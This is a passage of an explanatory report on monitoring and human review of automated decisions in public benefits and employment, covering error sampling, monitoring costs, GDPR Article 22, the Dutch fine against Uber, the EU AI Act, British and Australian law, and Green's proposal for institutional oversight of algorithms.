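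Complaints contain facts that no log contains, and they cost little to collect. The number of complaints, like the number of appeals, is a poor measure of error, so agencies learn more by reading complaints for patterns and then checking a random sample of decisions for the suspected fault. For example, five complaints about payslips from one employer would be a good reason to re-decide every claim from that employer's staff.

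An *expiry date* ends a system's authorisation unless someone renews it. There is little evidence that expiry dates lead to serious reviews, and renewal can become routine. The American programme that re-examines unemployment claims, for example, needs periodic approval from the White House budget office. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026), its current approval lasts until 31 August 2028, and the latest renewal changed only the date and the estimated hours of work in a 2009 handbook. The handbook may have needed no other change. But an agency that wants renewal to be a real decision should require fresh error rates with each application and keep a workable alternative ready, because officials will renew almost anything if the only other option is to stop paying claims.

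These methods compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, official advice to American federal agencies, recommends combining methods such as peer review, random samples and targeted checks. It also advises agencies to test periodically whether their quality assurance achieves its aims.

### Monitors that need checking

Software can monitor far more cases than people can. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor that works without knowing the correct answers. It measures how strongly other plausible models disagree with the deployed model on new cases and raises an alarm when the disagreement is unusually high. The researchers tested D3M on image and health-care data. Under certain assumptions, it is guaranteed to raise few false alarms, but its detection rate varied more between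 repeated runs.

No monitor of this type can detect a change only in which answers are right, as happened with the housing agency's claimants who had two employers. Someone has to investigate the claims to find such a change.

Software can also supply the missing answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes work by Coombs and colleagues, who used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compared them with an imaging model's predictions. Local staff examined the discrepancies and fed confirmed results back into the monitoring.

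The extracted diagnoses can be wrong too. If a model makes yes-or-no predictions with a true error rate of 5%, and the software that reads the reports independently gets 4% of the answers wrong, the two will disagree in 8.6% of cases. That is above the alarm limit of 8.3%, even though the model has not changed. Recording the baseline with the same software would remove this problem until the supplier updates the software or the radiologists change how they write. People therefore need to keep checking a sample of the monitor's answers, including cases in which it found nothing wrong.

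### What monitoring costs

A thorough re-decision takes far longer than a quick review. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Operations Guide* (2013) gives 9.11 hours per investigation for the American unemployment programme, and the latest official estimate is 10.2. An older notice from the department put the annual total at about 476,000 hours and $18.9 million, or roughly $400 a case. If the national agency's re-decisions took 10.2 hours each, 400 a month would occupy about 34 full-time staff and 1,600 about 135, allowing a fifth of a 35-hour week for meetings, training and leave. Many decisions need less investigation than an unemployment claim, but the cost explains why agencies settle for rereading the file.

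A small agency has to review almost as many cases as a large one to reach the same precision, so monitoring is a heavier burden for small agencies. The ten American states with the smallest workloads re-examine 360 payments a year, while the rest re-examine 480. Small agencies that use the same software could pool their samples, but the combined results might then hide a fault at just one of them.

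Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. An investigator who calls an employer may reveal that someone has claimed benefits. Comparing groups requires data such as nationality or disability, which an agency may have deliberately kept out of its model. Amsterdam left nationality out of Smart Check but needed it to discover that the model treated people of different nationalities differently. An agency can reduce the privacy risk by storing such data separately, limiting access to the monitoring team and deleting the data on a fixed schedule. But the detailed logs that help it find harmed claimants also reveal more about them, so it cannot remove the risk entirely.

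### Does finding errors reduce them?

The best test of random quality checks had a discouraging result. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide disputes about veterans' benefits. Staff attorneys reviewed 5–10% of the board's draft decisions and, if they found a legal error, wrote to the judge so that it could be corrected. The board chose the drafts at random, so the researchers could compare reviewed cases with similar unreviewed ones.

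The review made no detectable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often their cases came back to the board for further work. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* reports that the board nevertheless told Congress its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate. The board reached these figures by counting errors very leniently. When reviewers had found no error and the veteran appealed further, the case came back nearly three quarters of the time. This is hard to reconcile with 95% accuracy, though it does not mean that three quarters of all decisions were faulty, because appealed cases are more likely than others to contain errors.

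These were human decisions, and an agency can correct software more uniformly than it can change the habits of 90 judges. But an agency using software would have the same incentive to report a flattering number. The board measured its own performance, and its funding depended partly on the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, later found that the board still had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

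Measurement does not guarantee improvement, even when it is more independent. O'Rourke reports that national improper refusal rates for unemployment benefit have mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011, although investigators have sampled refusals since 2001. The rates might have been higher without this sampling programme, but states have evidently not used its findings to reduce them much.

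Critics of continuous oversight can therefore object that it is expensive and intrusive, and that it may produce reassuring numbers for an agency that has no intention of changing. Robodebt's officials, for example, had evidence of false debts. Supporters can reply that an agency cannot know whether it needs to change without measurements, and that published results give legislators, courts and journalists evidence to use against an agency that is reluctant to change. This reply is convincing if outsiders can see the error rates and how the agency calculated them, and if someone outside the agency assesses the results.

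### Single cases or trends?

If reviewers of individual cases miss many errors, an agency might do better to have them study samples and trends. At the housing agency, an officer who spent 20 minutes on each of the 950 monthly refusals would need about 317 hours a month. If the officer caught 60% of the wrongful refusals, this would prevent 240 of them a month. An analyst might instead discover that the model wrongly refuses 16% of the 1,000 eligible shift workers. A correction that halved this rate would prevent 80 wrongful refusals a month without further case reviews.

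In this example, the officer prevents more errors, but only as long as she keeps working at the same standard. The analyst's correction lasts until conditions change, and she may find other faults to correct. But a wrongly refused claimant outside the sample gets no help until the agency finds and fixes the fault, and she may have lost her home by then.

The sensible balance between individual review and sampling depends on how much a delay would harm the claimant. For refusals of rent support, the agency should keep a proper checkpoint and staff the sampling with people moved from less useful work, such as approving payments that reviewers almost never change. For decisions it can reverse quickly and with little harm to the person, such as the order in which it answers routine enquiries, it could drop individual review and rely on samples. Some officers should do both individual review and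 sampling, because someone who has telephoned employers and read payslips will better understand what an odd pattern in the figures might mean.

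## What do laws on human intervention require, and do they secure it?

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part in the decision or be available afterwards, but few require evidence that this person improves the decisions. The most influential provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

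### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone housing benefit has a legal effect, and rejecting a loan application can have a similarly significant effect. Choosing which shoes to advertise to someone normally has neither effect. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

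An organisation may still automate such a decision completely in three situations:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that only two of these exceptions, contract and consent, expressly entitle the person to contest the decision with a human being. If a national law authorises the automation, the person's protection depends on the safeguards in that law. This matters most for public bodies. A parliament could allow the fictional housing agency to refuse the warehouse worker's claim automatically, and whether an official would then hear her objection would depend largely on the wording of the law.

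The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, because an officer who clicks "approve" on every refusal is technically involved. European regulators have tried to prevent this by advising that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

A Dutch court applied a similar test to the cases of four Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged them for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber had the burden of proof, which helped the drivers because only the company knew what its reviewers had done.

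### Scores that someone else follows

Article 22 seemed to leave a gap when one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score to a lender, which then refused the applicant a loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. But the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so nobody could have given the applicant a full explanation.

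In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The credit agency must then comply with Article 22, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly relies on the score, but one that refuses 60 may have looked at other evidence. Baum and Laux regard where to set the threshold as a question of legal interpretation, which causal analysis can clarify but not settle.

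Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that European and British guidance has warned organisations that their decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. Such a warning, or a regulator's count of overrides, gives reviewers a reason to disagree whether or not the software is wrong. If software gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer reverses 50 at random to look independent, she will on average correct 2.5 errors and add 47.5, raising the total from 50 to 95. Organisations would find it harder to fake the information and authority that the Dutch court asked about.

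### Has the EU reworded the article?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that included a new version of Article 22. At present, a company's claim that it needs to automate a decision for a contract can be weakened if a person could make the decision equally well. Turki explains that under the proposal, a human alternative would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary.

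For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against its drivers, because it could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with them. The proposal would also give companies more grounds to refuse requests for personal data, for example when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them.

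The institute's point about evidence is persuasive, because a driver who cannot find out whether a person reviewed her case will struggle to show that nobody did. The institute does represent workers' interests, however, and nobody can be sure how a court would have ruled under different law.

The EU had not adopted these changes by mid-November 2026. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes several changes to the GDPR in that position, none of them to Article 22. Negotiations will begin once the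 European Parliament has its own position, so the Commission's wording could still return.

Drivers and couriers also have more specific protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate a worker's account, which removes most of the argument over whether a decision was "solely" automated. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, warns that weaker GDPR rights could still deprive workers of the evidence they need to enforce the directive.

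### The fine against Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers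 enough about these decisions, and stated that the company has since stopped the violations. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, attributes the finding of unlawful automated decision-making to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

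Uber's claim about permanent deactivations directly contradicts the authority's findings, so the appeal may depend partly on Uber's records. Its defence that drivers can dispute a suspension is weaker. Under Article 22, later human review is a safeguard for an automated decision that an exception allows, and it does not make the decision a human one. The figure of 126 does not cover the whole case, since it counts only one year out of five and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud. Uber's better argument may be that a short suspension does not affect a driver significantly enough for the ban to apply, though the lost income might significantly affect a driver with rent due.

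Mills & Reeve puts the fine at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about half the maximum for this kind of violation. The firm advises companies to keep a human available for people who feel that automation has treated them unfairly. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a company without a valid exception needs a person to make the original decision.

A penalty of this size gives other companies a strong reason to check their systems. But it came four years after the last of the events and six years after the first complaint, and the money does not go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

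### The EU AI Act

The AI Act approaches the problem from the other end. It regulates the design, use and monitoring of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It divides the main duties between the *provider*, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it:

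| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | What this could mean for housing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The officer's screen shows which payslip led to a refusal and lets her reverse it |
| 26 | The deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it presents a serious risk | The agency gives officers enough time per file and tells the supplier about repeated errors |
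| 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | The supplier asks its customers how many refusals turned out to be wrong |

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

These duties come much closer to requiring a working check than the word "solely" does. A supplier can't satisfy them by adding an override button that nobody understands, and an agency can't satisfy them by assigning an untrained officer. But the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Requiring a system's design to help people stay aware of automation bias is also a weak protection if awareness changes little. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals warned about biased advice followed that advice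 as often as others followed fair advice. Article 72 has a similar weakness, since a supplier can analyse only the errors that its customers discover.

The Act also covers less than Article 22 in one respect. Article 22 applies to automated decisions based on personal data, whatever the technology, while the Act applies to AI systems. Its definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

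These duties for high-risk systems are not yet enforceable. The EU originally planned to apply them from August 2026 to systems classified by their use, such as benefits and recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. Member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the postponement is now law.

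There is a reasonable case for waiting, because suppliers cannot easily build to a standard that does not exist. But in the meantime, a claimant refused benefits by a model in 2026 has to rely on Article 22 and national law.

### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened its limits on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British company can now rely on its legitimate interests to make significant decisions entirely by software. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. The company has to tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the result and obtain a human review. Mills & Reeve cautions that Uber's treatment of its drivers might also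 have been unlawful in Britain.

In practice, this moves human review from before the decision to after it. That saves work on undisputed cases, but it makes the protection depend on who complains. Job applicants may be especially unlikely to ask for a review, since many never learn why an employer turned them down.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to make up for some of this through guidance. It examined how some employers use automation in recruitment and found benefits, particularly in the early stages, but also inconsistent human involvement and a need for better monitoring. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) summarises what the ICO expects: regular tests and monthly reviews for bias, clear information for applicants, and caution about letting software make the final decision. Monthly reviews would cover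 applicants who never complain, which a right to human review cannot do. The ICO consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in its September 2026 report on AI, concluding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply a product of the software's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that they also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have. Crick, writing in a personal capacity, praises the government's *AI Playbook* and discloses that he is chief scientific adviser to the department responsible for it.

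An officer who sees "refuse" before she opens the file may already fall short of the committee's standard, however much authority she has. The committee also recommended an AI bill, an independent statutory oversight body and approval of high-risk systems before use. These remain recommendations, which the government has no duty to adopt.

### Australia and Washington State

In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the Australian government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, which Australia is still working on. Meanwhile, a 2026 bill on disability insurance would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which are decisions that require judgement and not just calculation.

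This would do the opposite of the 2022 amendment on unemployment payments, which made automatic cancellations unlawful because no official had exercised judgement. If a law assigns that judgement to software, the lack of an official no longer makes the decision unlawful, but the software still cannot consider circumstances that nobody has recorded. The home-care algorithm already has this weakness.

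Some US states regulate particular uses of algorithms. A Washington State law of 2020, in force since July 2021, lets public agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review", defined as review by trained people who have the authority to alter the decision. Before it starts using the system, an agency also has to write an accountability report, invite public comment, hold community meetings and publish the final report. The review requirement has the usual weakness that a trained person with full authority may still miss most false matches. The steps required before launch concern whether the agency should use the system at all.

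### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Green thinks human oversight is the wrong safeguard for lawmakers to rely on. He collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk assessment tools. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does, fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

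Green argues that no good evidence supports banning solely automated decisions, relying on human discretion or requiring meaningful human involvement. A ban does not cover software that only advises people, as it already does in courts and child protection services. Discretion often makes results worse, because people are poor at judging which outputs are wrong. The documents that called for meaningful involvement did not define it precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to override the software, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily. Green says that people tend to override it badly, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and that overreliance persists even after training.

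Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. This criticism would still apply if reviewers were somewhat better. His clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried that the scores might be inaccurate and that relying on them might be unfair to the defendant, so it required a list of warnings and insisted that judges use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

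Human oversight also lets organisations claim credit for the software and blame people for its failures. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology's suppliers blamed the operators. The police chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed sloppy investigators, who had not chosen to buy it.

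### Institutional oversight

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. He calls this *institutional oversight*, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses should be banned however accurate the software is, and Green puts facial recognition by police among them. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake:

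| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides alone or takes the main role | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

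At the housing agency, checking whether someone's income is below the legal limit needs little discretion. Well-tested software could do it if the payroll data are reliable. Deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a late form needs more discretion, so an officer should do it. The grid doesn't specify how accurate an algorithm must be to count as trustworthy.

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it has to show that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by tests with the officials who will use the system. The agency also has to plan how to monitor the officials' behaviour after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

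In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model. City departments there need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They submit a report on the technology's purpose and effects, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, receives comments and has to answer them.

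### What if human review works?

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Staff at the Allegheny County child-protection hotline resisted miscalculated scores, and a tenth of the bail judges in one large city outperformed the algorithm. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but gives it little weight compared with the studies that found otherwise.

Those exceptions count against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They are a much weaker objection to his procedure, which allows any form of review that an agency can show to be effective. Allegheny County could have submitted its staff's record as evidence. Letting an agency assume, without checking, that its reviewers resemble the best tenth of judges would be hard to defend.

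The reply does expose a problem with the tests he proposes. An online experiment that showed volunteers only a score and a short summary would have left out the caller's account and the family's history, which probably helped the hotline staff most. The county might then have rejected a review that worked. Agencies should therefore also test review under real working conditions, for example by planting errors during a pilot.

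Green's burden of proof is also uneven, because an agency has to produce evidence for a new algorithm but not for the process it would replace. That process may be no better, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping things as they are, but his procedure would be fairer if the agency's report had to include the error rates of its current process.

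Human review also has uses that tests of accuracy do not measure. If the housing agency's model gets the warehouse worker's income wrong, she needs someone to show her payslips to, and a council's careful approval of the model two years earlier does not provide that. Green objects to treating human oversight as sufficient, but he does not want to abolish it. An enforceable right to reach a competent official is compatible with all his other proposals.

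### Can public approval become a rubber stamp?

Approval by an elected body, like approval by a tired officer, can involve no real scrutiny. Australia's Cabinet, for example, approved the proposal that became Robodebt based on a document that did not mention income averaging.

Lack of time is a problem here too. If a city's departments submit 60 reports a year and the council sets aside ten hours for them, each report gets ten minutes. A department could then defend a harmful system by pointing out that elected representatives had approved it in public, which would protect its managers just as an officer's signature on a refusal does.

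The two-stage design is a partial answer, because a council that must see error rates before it votes is harder to mislead than one given a general description. If Australia's Cabinet had read the department's 2014 analysis of averaging, it would have struggled to claim ignorance later. But the officials who wrote the misleading submission would also have written the report Green proposes, so someone outside the agency should check the evidence first.

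A council could also focus on the systems that can do the most harm, and let its approval expire unless the agency returns with new results. Courts can also help. Green notes that American judges often examine whether an agency responded to the public's comments on a new regulation. If the same rule applied to algorithms, a group such as Amsterdam's Participation Council could still lose the vote, but the agency would have to answer its objections in a form a judge could review.
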